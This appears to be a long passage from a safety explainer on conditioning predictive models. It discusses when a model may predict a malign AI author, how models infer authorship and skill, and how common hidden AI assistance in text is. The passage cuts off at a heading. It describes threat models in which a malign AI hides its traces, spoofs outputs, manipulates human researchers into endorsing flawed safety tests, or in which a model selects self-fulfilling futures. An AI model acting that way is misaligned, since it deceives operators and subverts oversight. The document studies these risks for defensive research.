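The chances that different outputs have an AI author need not be independent. Suppose the model assigns a probability close to either 0 or 1 to hostile AIs existing, but the operators don't know which, and think there is a 1% chance that it is close to 1. Then either all hundred outputs have human authors or all have an AI author, and the total risk stays at 1% however many outputs the operators collect. If the model itself assigns a 1% probability to an AI author, it in effect samples the author again for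 each output, so the risk accumulates.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* expects a capable model to be much less uncertain about the world than its users are, which would help to correlate the outcomes. But it notes that a manipulative AI could weaken this protection by keeping its traces off the internet. The model would then stay uncertain, so a long series of outputs would be more likely to contain at least one from the AI. Hiding would not change the AI's average probability, so the AI would lose nothing in that respect.

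Operators could also run the same question several times and take the majority answer, so that many human outputs would outvote a malign one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this works only if producing the malign output is harmless in itself. It might not be if, for example, the model predicts that the AI would try to hack the computers it is running on.

Although risk accumulates across requests, splitting up a demanding task can reduce the total. Suppose a project has two unrelated parts, each of which humans would complete one time in a hundred. Humans would then complete the whole project one time in 10,000, so requesting it all at once carries a 50% risk in the invented case. Two separate requests carry a risk of 1% each, or about 2% in total. The formulas in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* imply that separate requests are safer whenever the probabilities of the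 two parts add up to less than about one. If both parts are likely, a single request is better, because every additional run gives an AI that already exists another opportunity to write the output. Splitting also requires a task that can be divided and an operator who can combine the results.

### Building one request on another

Some problems take many steps, each of which depends on the one before. An operator might ask for a year of research, present the result in a new prompt as existing work, and ask for the following year. Hubinger and colleagues warn against this. A year of excellent research is already unlikely, and the second prompt describes a world in which it appeared overnight, which is far less likely.

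Each round makes it less likely that humans wrote the whole series, while the chance that an AI existed from the start and spoofed everything stays about the same. If each new batch of research has, generously, a one in a hundred chance of coming from humans, the risk of AI authorship in the invented case is 1% in the first round, 50% in the second and 99% in the third. A hundred separate requests of the same difficulty would carry a lower total risk than the third round alone.

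This process has a limit, because the model will eventually infer that a predictive model like itself wrote the research. Hubinger and colleagues consider this inference dangerous too, since the predictor that the model rates most likely may not be safe. They conclude that the problem rules out most forms of *factored cognition*, in which people break a hard question into smaller ones and pass the answers from one run of a model to the next.

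Researchers can still read an output, learn from it and ask a better question. The risk comes from telling the model that the earlier output was already part of the world. If the new question doesn't mention the earlier research, and a person could plausibly have asked it anyway, the improbability of that research doesn't carry over. But this requires a person between steps, so a long chain of reasoning can go no faster than people can follow it.

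### A second floor from simulated data

A model might also assign some probability to its training data having come from a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues call the resulting danger *anthropic capture*. A future malign AI could run many simulations of the model's situation to influence its predictions. If the model assigned a high probability to being inside one of them, it might predict that whoever runs the simulation is about to change the world. The malign AI could then steer the model's output by choosing those changes.

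The model might give a high probability to being in a simulation from the start, or only after an improbable request. A lucky result from a random number generator, for instance, might suggest that someone controlling a simulation arranged it. The initial probability of being in a simulation therefore sets a second floor, which works like the first. In the invented case, a request that humans would meet one time in a thousand carried a 9% risk. If the model also gives an initial probability of 1 in 10,000 to a simulation whose controllers would arrange the requested observation, the combined risk is about 17%.

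This floor is harder to lower. Training on older data reduces the chance that a malign AI already existed, but a simulation could contain old data as easily as new. An operator also can't rule out a simulation by adding observations to the prompt, since anything people could observe in the real world could also appear in a simulated one. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes that the model can't consider simulations, so the paper's calculations cover only the first floor.

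Whether the second floor exists in practice depends on what the model has learned about the source of its data. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model might have a specific, physical understanding of how people collect text from the internet, and predict only what that process would pick up. It would then have no reason to predict the contents of a simulation, which would be a different source. Alternatively, the model might search through every process that could have produced its data, including a simulation.

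A model doesn't need the simulation hypothesis to do well in training, so it may never learn to represent that hypothesis. That is a reason to give this floor less weight than the first, which rests on what a model learns about AI systems from a great deal of ordinary text. Hubinger and colleagues are less reassured, because a model that learned a general search procedure would consider simulations as a side effect. They doubt that careful prompting or the basic training methods they discuss can settle the matter, and think confidence would probably require tools for examining the model's internals.

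## Do language models infer who wrote a text and how skilled the author was?

The safeguard assumes that a model infers who wrote a text and uses that inference to predict the next words. GPT-3.5 may have done this when it credited its own essay to "an AI writer", but Hubinger and colleagues had only a few samples from one fine-tuned model, too few to be sure.

They also showed this model excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether each was authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, so it could infer to some extent when a text could have been written. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report dated July of snow in New York. A model of that generation made such inferences erratically at best.

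The safeguard works only if a model picks up signs of who wrote a text and how skilled they were, and uses those signs when it continues the text. Both are easiest to check in chess, because players have ratings and computers can score their moves.

### Player skill inside chess models

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to predict the next character in text records of 16 million games from the website Lichess. The records contained only the moves, not the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill.

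Karvonen then tested whether the models represent a player's skill internally, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes classified the player with the white pieces as rated either below 1550 or above 2050, and were right 90.5% of the time for the larger model and 88.6% for the smaller one. Probes on untrained models with random weights were right about 70% of the time, so only the remaining 20 percentage points or so reflect what the models had learned. The task was also fairly easy because it excluded players rated between the two thresholds. A probe that estimated the rating itself was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained model.

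A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Karvonen also edited the models' internal activity. He averaged this activity over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference. He then added or subtracted this difference while a model played 5,000 games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. The table gives the win rates.

| Model and starting position | Unedited | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
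|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger model, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller model, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The games with random openings are the most relevant to the safeguard. Karvonen suggests that the models inferred from the senseless early moves that the players were weak, and so predicted weak play. The probe supports this, classifying 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding skill recovered much, but not all, of the lost strength, so the unfamiliar positions probably hurt the models in other ways too. If language models work similarly, a prompt full of careless mistakes could lead a model to produce careless work even when it can do better.

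Later chess models mostly don't have to infer skill. The model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) takes the players' skill levels as input. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) does infer skill, but it does so explicitly, by training a separate model for each skill group and assigning a game to the group whose model gave the moves the highest probability.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside the chess model Maia-2 when it receives a different rating. Maia-2 predicts the move that a human with a given rating would make, including mistakes. The researchers gathered more than a million positions in which it predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They then used probes to test whether its internal state still encoded 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were about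 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed between the lowest rating and the highest. Retraining only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move, raised the model's share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

So in these positions, a weak player's rating leaves the model's knowledge in place but changes how that knowledge affects the move. This fits the safeguard's assumption that the specified author shapes the output. It also means that an operator who names an average researcher and gets average work hasn't learned what the model could do under another name. The evidence is limited because Maia-2 receives the rating directly, and Jiao and colleagues chose positions where the rating was known to matter. They studied chess because proficiency and knowledge are hard to measure in ordinary language, and nobody has yet shown the same pattern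 for skills such as research.

### Naming the author of an unsigned text

The first evidence that models can identify the writer of ordinary prose was anecdotal. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from unpublished drafts, including text from her high school years. Stevens (2026) tried this with his own writing in *Claude knows who you are*. In a private chat without his name, Claude responded that it knew nothing about him, but it reliably identified him from his prose, even though he considers himself a very minor internet personality.

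In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Their best evidence comes from 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model tested whose weights are public, named the right reviewer for 5.4%.

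Success depended heavily on how familiar the author was to the model. Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, but 69% of those from accounts with more than 500 posts in the past year. Desai and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the names of various authors and asked how familiar it was with each. It then correctly attributed 92% of new stories by authors it reported knowing well, and fewer than 2% of texts by authors it reported not knowing at all.

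These results support the advice to name somebody whose writing appears in the training data. As an easy first check, an operator can ask the model how familiar it is with that person's writing. But the results also suggest that a byline may fail if the prompt then includes several pages in another person's style, because a capable model could treat the mismatch as evidence that the byline is false.

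The study does not show how much of this ability depends on style. The subjects a reviewer knows and the objections they raise can also identify them, and having an AI paraphrase a text only partly protected its author from being identified. A model could also identify an author without judging how skilled they are. For example, it could recognise a reviewer from a complaint they often make without representing whether that complaint is usually right.

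### Telling AI text from human text

Desai and colleagues also asked whether a human or an AI had written a document's prose, and whether a human or an AI had come up with its ideas. They ran 72 models on a sample of 860 documents. The table shows how accuracy has changed.

| Model | Accuracy on prose | Accuracy on ideas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 55% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 75% | 80% |
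| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 94% | 97% |

Among the models scored on a standard index of general capability, accuracy correlated strongly with that score (0.94). On a larger set of 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. It wrongly labelled the prose as AI-written in only one of 9,687 human documents.

The models may have seen some of these documents in training, since the collections are public. But on 200 stories from after the models' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. For 1,000 newer news articles, nobody had confirmed who wrote them, so the researchers could only check whether the models agreed with Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the paper's authors.

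When the models explained their verdicts, they cited hedged claims as a sign of AI prose, explicitly stated themes and morals as a sign of AI ideas, and precise factual and technical detail as a sign of human ideas. So in ordinary documents, expertise seems to suggest a human author. This is encouraging for requests that ask only for what a human could plausibly write, but it doesn't rule out the danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe, which arises when the work is better than any human's. The benchmark contains ordinary essays, reviews, news and fiction, where human specialists could easily have supplied the detail.

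Dates in the text had little influence on three of the four models tested. Desai and colleagues took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026, which should make an AI author more plausible for documents with older dates. For both prose and ideas, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four verdicts, no more than when they were rerun on the same text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts on ideas, 29 of them towards an AI. For the stronger models, the rest of the text may have been such strong evidence that the date hardly mattered. An operator who puts an early date at the top of a prompt to make a human author more likely should therefore not expect it to outweigh text that reads like an AI's.

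### Recognising their own writing

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text, so in a long answer it is soon continuing mostly its own words. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if the model infers that it is the author, almost any continuation is a correct prediction, because whatever it writes is what it would have written. This makes it very hard to guarantee anything about the output. They suspect that models will find it easier to recognise their own text than to write text they can't recognise, because some things are easier to check than to produce. For example, it is easy to check that two large primes multiply to a given number, but extremely hard to find the primes from that number.

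Early experiments on whether models can recognise their own text gave conflicting results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to do this, and Laine and colleagues found that some models did clearly better than chance. But Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability, because models chose the answer they considered best, whoever had written it.

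Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found a similar negative result for ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a tenth of the texts, then judged whether it had written each one. Always denying authorship would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. When they had to choose the author from a list of the ten models, they did about as well as chance. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often associated high-quality writing with these families, a crude inference from skill to author that was usually wrong.

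Newer models do far better at one part of this task, identifying which company's model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for at least 97% of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but they rarely named the exact model. Fable 5.2 did so for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025 and for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The internet contains little text by a new model, so even a very capable one may recognize its maker's style without being able to distinguish its own writing from its predecessors'.

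*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could recognise one-sentence news summaries it had written. The model gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, and a probability near zero for those by humans. But the probability was similarly high for summaries by its base model, the version from before its training as an assistant. When the model had written summaries in character, the probability was 0.89 for a librarian's and 0.05 for a pirate's. The model therefore seems to rely on whether the prose sounds like an AI assistant, rather than on a record of its own work. The experiment used only one model and about thirty summaries for each comparison.

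### Answering a question about the author and continuing the text

Most of these studies asked a model about a text's author. The safeguard depends on what happens when the model simply continues a text without being asked about its author. G. and Lindsey (2026) measured both cases in *From Simulation to Enaction*.

They first had five assistant models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. At each word, they measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is lower when the model is more confident about what comes next. Every model was most confident when reading its own answers. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. So larger assistants respond differently to their own text even when they aren't asked who wrote it.

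Base models did not show this effect. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B was about equally confident whether an answer came from its assistant version or from another company's model. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers published intermediate versions, the effect was absent after the initial training on prediction. It appeared once the model had trained on example conversations, and grew with further training. This is mildly reassuring for an operator who uses a pure predictor, the kind of model Hubinger and colleagues designed the safeguard for. But every text in the comparison came from an AI, so the experiment didn't test whether a base model distinguishes AI authors from human ones.

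G. and Lindsey then asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to report explicitly whether somebody else had started an answer it had given. The prompts were open-ended, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and the researchers sometimes wrote the first few words of the answer themselves ("Haggis is"). In the examples they studied most closely, the model usually detected this.

To find out how, they let the model name any food, then replaced its stored representation of the question with that of a question about haggis. After this, the model wrongly reported that somebody had started its answer for it. The replacement had the same effect even when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the model reported. So the model compared the question with the answer only when it had to report. Further tests showed that this comparison did not use the internal signals of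 surprise that affect the model's confidence as it writes.

The high detection scores show what a model can work out from a text when asked, which may be more than it takes into account when it predicts the next word. A question about authorship can trigger a comparison that the model would never have made while continuing the same text. Desai and colleagues also asked their models to list observations and weigh them before answering, and GPT-6.1 Sol became more than ten points better at identifying human ideas in AI prose when it had to explain its answer.

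One of their results suggests that the gap is small for familiar authors. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 88% of comments by the Reddit users most familiar to it when it reasoned very little, and 89% when it reasoned as much as possible. For users who were only slightly familiar, the extra reasoning raised its score from 8% to 38%. If a model can identify a familiar author almost immediately, it is more plausible that the author's identity also affects an ordinary continuation. For an obscure author, the model may have the relevant information but never combine it unless asked who wrote the text.

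Direct evidence that an inferred author changes the quality of a continuation still comes mainly from Karvonen's chess models. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes related earlier work on a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Ackerman and a colleague found a direction in its internal activity that they could adjust to make it claim or deny having written a text. To run the equivalent of Karvonen's experiment on a language model, researchers would adjust its estimate of an author's skill, then check whether the research or code it writes gets better or worse.

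### Would a model credit expert work to a human or an AI?

Hubinger and colleagues proposed a more direct test of the inference behind the safeguard. Researchers would show a language model an expert's attempt at a task and an amateur's, and ask whether a human or an AI produced each. They would then check whether its answers fit how good humans and AI systems currently are at that task. In chess, for instance, the model should be more likely to answer "AI" for a brilliant game than for a clumsy one, while in a field where human experts still lead, brilliant work should make it more likely to answer "human".

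No published study appears to have run this test. Desai and colleagues come closest, but they don't sort documents by the author's skill or compare the models' verdicts with how well humans and AI systems perform the task.

A sound version would need work from strong and weak human authors and from strong and weak AI systems. If all the expert work came from humans and all the amateur work from AI systems, a model could get every answer right from style alone. Tasks with little room for style, such as chess games, numerical forecasts and formal proofs, would also help. The researchers should use work that no model has seen and have it scored by people or programs that don't know its source. The scores would also show whether humans or AI systems are currently better at each task.

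The model should give a probability, because a yes-or-no answer hides small changes. Suppose it gives a 40% chance that a computer played an amateurish game and a 90% chance for an excellent one. The odds that a computer played have risen from 2:3 to 9:1, a factor of 13.5. This factor measures how strongly the model treats skill as evidence of an AI, separately from any general tendency to attribute games to computers. An operator could compare the factor across fields and expect requests for excellent work to be riskier in fields where it is high.

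The researchers should also ask the model whether humans or AI systems are better at each task. AI systems keep improving after a model's training data ends, so the model may attribute to humans work that only AI systems can now do. Its inference would be sound but based on old information. This error would raise the probability the model assigns to a human author, which is what an operator wants.

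A model's answers may not reflect what it uses when predicting text, so the test needs a second part without questions. In chess, researchers could give a base model the first thirty moves of two games, one between top computers and one between human grandmasters, and let it continue each. If it has inferred the kind of player, its later moves should resemble a computer's in the first game and a grandmaster's in the second. They could also label the same game 1990 or 2022 to see whether the model draws different conclusions from each date, as Hubinger and colleagues expect a well-informed observer to do. For written work, they could leave a space for a byline and measure the probability the model gives to human and AI authors.

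Neither part can include research beyond human ability, because there are no examples to show the model. For such research, Hubinger and colleagues suggest telling a model that somebody has built, for example, working molecular nanotechnology, and asking whether humans or AI systems did it. An operator could ask the same question about each item on a planned list of requests and remove any that the model predicts an AI would have fulfilled.

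## Why might a model assume hidden AI help when a human is named?

A byline doesn't show how its author worked, so a model that reads "by Dr X, March 2026" may accept that Dr X published the text and still infer that an AI system wrote much of it. Such *hidden AI assistance* can range from light editing to manipulation by a hostile AI. A model might infer it because Dr X may have used AI tools, the byline or date may be false, or an AI may have influenced what Dr X believes and therefore writes. The prompt can also lead to this inference if it contains the model's own earlier writing or looks like a prompt rather than a real document.

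### People who write with AI tools

In some fields, named authors now usually have AI help. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They started with 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", whose use in biomedical abstracts had jumped by 2024. They projected each word's frequency from its trend between 2018 and 2022, before chatbots became common, and compared the projection with the word's actual frequency.

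For example, they expected "these" to appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Suppose every AI-assisted abstract contained the word. The half that lacked it would then all come from unassisted authors, who leave it out 67% of the time, so at most 75% of abstracts were unassisted and at least 25% had AI help. In general:

share with AI help ≥ (observed frequency − expected frequency) ÷ (1 − expected frequency)

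Holzwarth and colleagues applied this formula to large sets of words and estimated that 77% of papers from 2025 had AI help. The estimate for December alone was 89%, with a standard error of three percentage points. A paper counts as having AI help if AI changed any part of it, even by light editing. For random 255-word passages, the December estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

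The estimate depends on extending a trend for three years after it ended. It is too high if scientists have picked up chatbot vocabulary themselves, and too low if they have learned to avoid the telltale words. A simulation recovered known rates to within two points, but it took the human word frequencies as given, so it did not test the extended trend. A figure of this size is plausible given a publisher's survey from mid-2025, in which over 70% of respondents used AI for writing assistance. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) put the share at more than 10% of all papers published in 2024, but it covered every field and used a simpler word count that tends to give low estimates.

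The rate in newspapers is much lower. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) ran the Pangram detector on 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025, and it labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but an outside evaluation found that the detector wrongly flags 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false alarms.

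Estimates for the web as a whole differ widely. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. On pages from before 2022, when hardly any text came from AI, its main detector, an open version of Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. In tests on labelled text, the detector caught about 73% of English text written entirely by AI, but only 36% of AI text in other languages. After correcting for these errors, the paper estimated that 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text.

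*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and open detector but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. The study did not correct for AI text the detector missed. If the detector missed as much as it did in the tests by Visokay and colleagues, a correction would raise the 10% to only about 14%, so most of the gap must have another cause. The two teams extracted text and set the threshold for flagging a page differently, and Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

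Both figures include pages people wrote long before chatbots existed, but an operator usually asks for something new. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, so the 35% figure may not hold for new pages in general.

AI may write an even larger share of new code at the companies that build these systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This self-reported figure counts only the lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and other software generated some of the remaining lines. According to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90% in January, and Microsoft's chief executive gave a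 figure of about 30% for his company in April 2025. The magazine also cites a study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. An accurate model therefore has good reason to predict code written by Claude when an operator names an Anthropic engineer as the author of some new code.

### Three explanations for one text

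The calculation that compared a human author with a malign AI needs a third possibility, a human with ordinary AI help. Suppose a model assigns the probabilities in the second column below before it considers the quality of the requested text. The third column shows how likely each kind of author would be to produce such a text. All the numbers are invented.

| Author | Probability beforehand | Chance of producing the text | Product | Probability afterwards |
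|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 16% |
| Human with ordinary AI help | 49.9% | 5% | 2.495% | 81% |
| Malign AI | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 3% |

The last column divides each product by the total of all three, which is 3.095%. The model initially gave almost equal probability to a human alone and a human with help, but the text's quality makes help five times as likely as no help. Although the operator named a human, the model will most likely predict a human working with an AI.

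The possibility of ordinary AI help can make the request safer. If AI tools did not exist and the model gave their 49.9% to humans working alone, the malign AI's share would be 9%. Ordinary help reduces that share to 3% because it provides a mundane explanation for good work. But some of the assistants could be malign, and in this example the benefit would disappear if more than about one in fourteen were.

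Ordinary help is much less reassuring for harder requests. If a human would produce the text one time in 10,000 alone and one time in 1,000 with help, the malign AI's share rises to 65%.

### How harmless is ordinary help?

If the author used AI only to correct grammar, the ideas and purpose are still the author's, and predicting the text is about as safe as predicting unassisted work. AI help with the content is riskier, even if the AI has no hostile aims. Russell and colleagues found made-up claims in 41% of the articles that Pangram labelled as AI-generated. An accurate prediction of such an article would reproduce this kind of error under a trusted journalist's name.

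The human contribution can also be very small. Anthropic describes a project from April 2026 in which Claude-based agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic also reports that it now produces code faster than people can comfortably review it. A model that learns about such workplaces may infer that the named author approved a text without checking it closely. A malign assistant would then have more opportunity to add something without the author noticing.

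The requested date also matters, because it affects which AI assistant the model predicts the human author used. Today's assistants may be mostly harmless, but a paper dated 2035 would be drafted with the assistants of 2035. If the model predicts that those will be deceptive, its output could include what a deceptive AI would write, even though the named author is human.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest a fallback for operators who can't be sure they have excluded AI from the predicted world. The prompt can mention that developers have agreed to build AI by a relatively safe method, so that any AI the model predicts is more likely to be benign. Operators would need to know which methods are safe, and every added detail makes the described world less likely. If the model predicts with high confidence that the method would fail, it will treat reports of success as a mistake or a deception,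 which makes it more likely to predict a manipulative AI.

### Choosing an author who works without AI

An operator can reduce the chance of AI help by choosing the author and publication carefully. The rates below vary widely, even between articles in the same newspapers.

| Kind of text | Share with signs of AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, first author in South Korea, 2025 | 85% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
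| Biomedical papers, first author in the UK, 2025 | 28% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Opinion pieces in three leading US newspapers, 2025 | 4.5% | Russell and colleagues |
| News articles in the same newspapers, 2025 | 0.7% | Russell and colleagues |
| Web pages on .com addresses, August 2026 | 29.5% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Web pages on .gov addresses, August 2026 | 5.8% | Visokay and colleagues |

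The methods differ too much to compare papers with web pages, and the UK figure has a standard error of seven points. The newspaper figures are more useful to an operator because they show that a famous name offers little protection against hidden AI use. The opinion pieces flagged for AI use included work by Nobel laureates, US senators and chief executives. On these figures, a staff reporter would be a safer choice than a famous guest writer.

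Naming an author with a documented habit of writing without AI would help more, provided that the model has information about the habit and treats it as reliable. Authors' own statements may not be enough. Of 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand, only seven disclosed AI use, and Gray cites evidence that researchers conceal or play down theirs. A model that has learned how rarely people disclose AI use will treat a missing disclosure as weak evidence that a text was written without it. A denial may not settle the matter either. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues note that nobody has reached a conclusion.

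The author's habits matter less if the text dates from before capable AI. Nobody in 2015 could have had a modern chatbot draft an essay, so if the model treats that date as real, its prediction can't rely on chatbot help. An early date also lowers the probability of a malign AI. In the invented example, if a date of 2015 rules out ordinary help and reduces the prior probability of a malign AI from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the malign AI's share falls from 3% to 0.1%.

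### False bylines and truthful tags

This benefit depends on the model treating the date as true. If it assigns even a 1% chance that the date is false and the text comes from the present, the risk in the example doubles to about 0.2%. A reference to a later event, a style that doesn't fit the named author, or work far beyond anything that author has published could all lower the model's confidence in the byline or date. Tests by Desai and colleagues suggest that such clues may outweigh both.

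The danger of a false byline depends on who the model predicts actually wrote the text. If it was a student putting a famous name on a mediocre essay, the operator gets a mediocre essay. But the model may predict text meant to exploit the reader's trust if the likely author is an AI posing as a trusted researcher.

Hubinger and colleagues propose tagging training text only with real web addresses and dates, which addresses the cause of this problem. They also say developers should make this policy as obvious to the model as possible, so it has little reason to expect forgeries. The model may still suspect some mislabelling, so they hope other observations in the prompt can provide enough evidence that the text comes from the claimed source.

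The plan to allow invented tags in prompts assumes that the model has learned to predict only the text developers collect for training. It might instead have learned to predict any text that resembles its training data. That would include prompts with invented tags, so the model might learn to treat tags as unreliable after all.

Even a truthful tag giving a text's web address and date doesn't show how the text was written. An opinion piece that a senator drafted with a chatbot would carry the newspaper's real address and date. Developers could add a tag for AI involvement, but for most recent text they don't know whether AI was involved. They could instead record a detector's verdict and label it as a verdict, which would be truthful even when the detector was wrong. The model could then learn how reliable such verdicts are, and an operator could ask for a text that a good detector had classified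 as human-written.

### Taking AI text out of the training data

Developers could go further and remove all AI-written text from the training data. The data would still include plenty about AI systems, but none of their output. Hubinger and colleagues hope the model might then learn that AI output never appears in the data it predicts, just as a camera fixed to a wall never films that wall. The model could then predict a human author every time, despite having learned that AI systems exist.

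They point out that this lesson is consistent with the data only if the filter catches all AI text. No current filter does. Given a million English web pages, a third of which contain AI text, a filter with the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for the open version of Pangram would discard about 30,000 human pages and leave about 92,000 AI pages, or 13% of the pages that remained. If a filter caught 97% of the AI pages, as Gemini 4 Carbon did with fully AI-written documents in tests by Desai and colleagues, that share would fall to about 1.5%. Lightly edited pages would probably be harder to catch.

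Removing only some of the AI text from the training data could still help. A model trained on data with AI text in 1.5% of it should be less likely to predict an AI author for an ordinary page than a model trained on data with AI text in a third of it. It would still have learned that some AI text remains after filtering, so it could predict an AI author when a request made one likely enough.

A cut-off date is a much cleaner filter. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a more accurate commercial detector, on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. But a developer who uses only such pages loses everything people have written since. It is also unclear what a model would learn from either kind of filter. Hubinger and colleagues stress that nobody understands in detail how models generalise from the way developers collect their data.

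### Could an AI manipulate the human author?

Their most serious objection to removing AI text is that a malign superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wants. Suppose an AI persuades a respected researcher that a flawed safety test is sound, and the researcher recommends the test in a competent paper. The byline is true and a human wrote every sentence, so neither truthful tags nor a perfect filter would exclude the paper. A limit on how good a text the operator may request wouldn't exclude it either, because the paper is no better than a human could write.

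This is the most dangerous form of hidden assistance, because the text serves a hostile purpose and nothing on its surface shows this. The objection shows that AI may have influenced a text written by a human, but it gives a model no reason to suspect manipulation behind every human text. Researchers recommend flawed tests without any help from an AI, so a paper recommending one is about as likely with a manipulator as without one. The model should therefore keep its estimate of the probability of manipulation close to what it was before seeing the paper.

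That changes if the prompt includes many endorsements, as in the example of Alice and her 47 solved problems, so an operator should use few testimonials. An early date also helps, because an AI that didn't exist yet can't have manipulated anyone. Naming an author who never uses AI tools doesn't help, because a person can absorb an AI's arguments without asking it to write anything.

AI can also influence writers when nobody intends it. Holzwarth and colleagues mention evidence that people have started to copy AI vocabulary in speech. If people pick up arguments and assumptions in the same way, a model that predicts what someone writes in 2026 will reproduce some AI influence, even if that person has never used a chatbot. This is more like the influence of any widely read author than like manipulation, but it means no recent text is certain to be purely human.

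### Text the model recognises as its own

An operator can undermine a human byline by placing the model's earlier output beneath it. Capable models are good at recognising text from their own developer's models, so that output may be stronger evidence of an AI author than the byline is of a human one. A long answer can also weaken the byline.

Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to stop models from predicting themselves, because a model that does this has little commercial use. They see less commercial pressure to fix two related problems. The model might infer from its own text that the author is an AI, and then predict a malign one. It might also start to consider how its predictions will affect the world.

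Their example of the second problem is a model that forecasts share prices. If investors act on its forecasts, a prediction that prices will drop can lead them to sell, which makes prices drop. A model that searches for self-fulfilling predictions is choosing among possible futures, and it has an incentive to select futures that are easy to predict over futures that are good for people.

One possible remedy is for people to commit in advance to ignoring the model's output if a random number generator produces a certain number, and then ask the model to predict what happens in that case. The prediction can't influence people who never read it. But the model may assign some probability to an AI having tampered with the generator, and other AI systems may still act on their guesses about what the model would have predicted. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably has to describe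 a world with no powerful AI, which is more demanding than excluding only malign AI.

They doubt that developers can stop a capable model from recognising its own writing. They would rather have it treat every input as a real web page and predict what follows, whoever wrote the page. We don't yet know whether training produces this habit. Until someone can check, an operator can at least fill prompts with human writing, keep answers short, and start each request from scratch rather than extending an earlier answer.

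### When the document looks like a prompt

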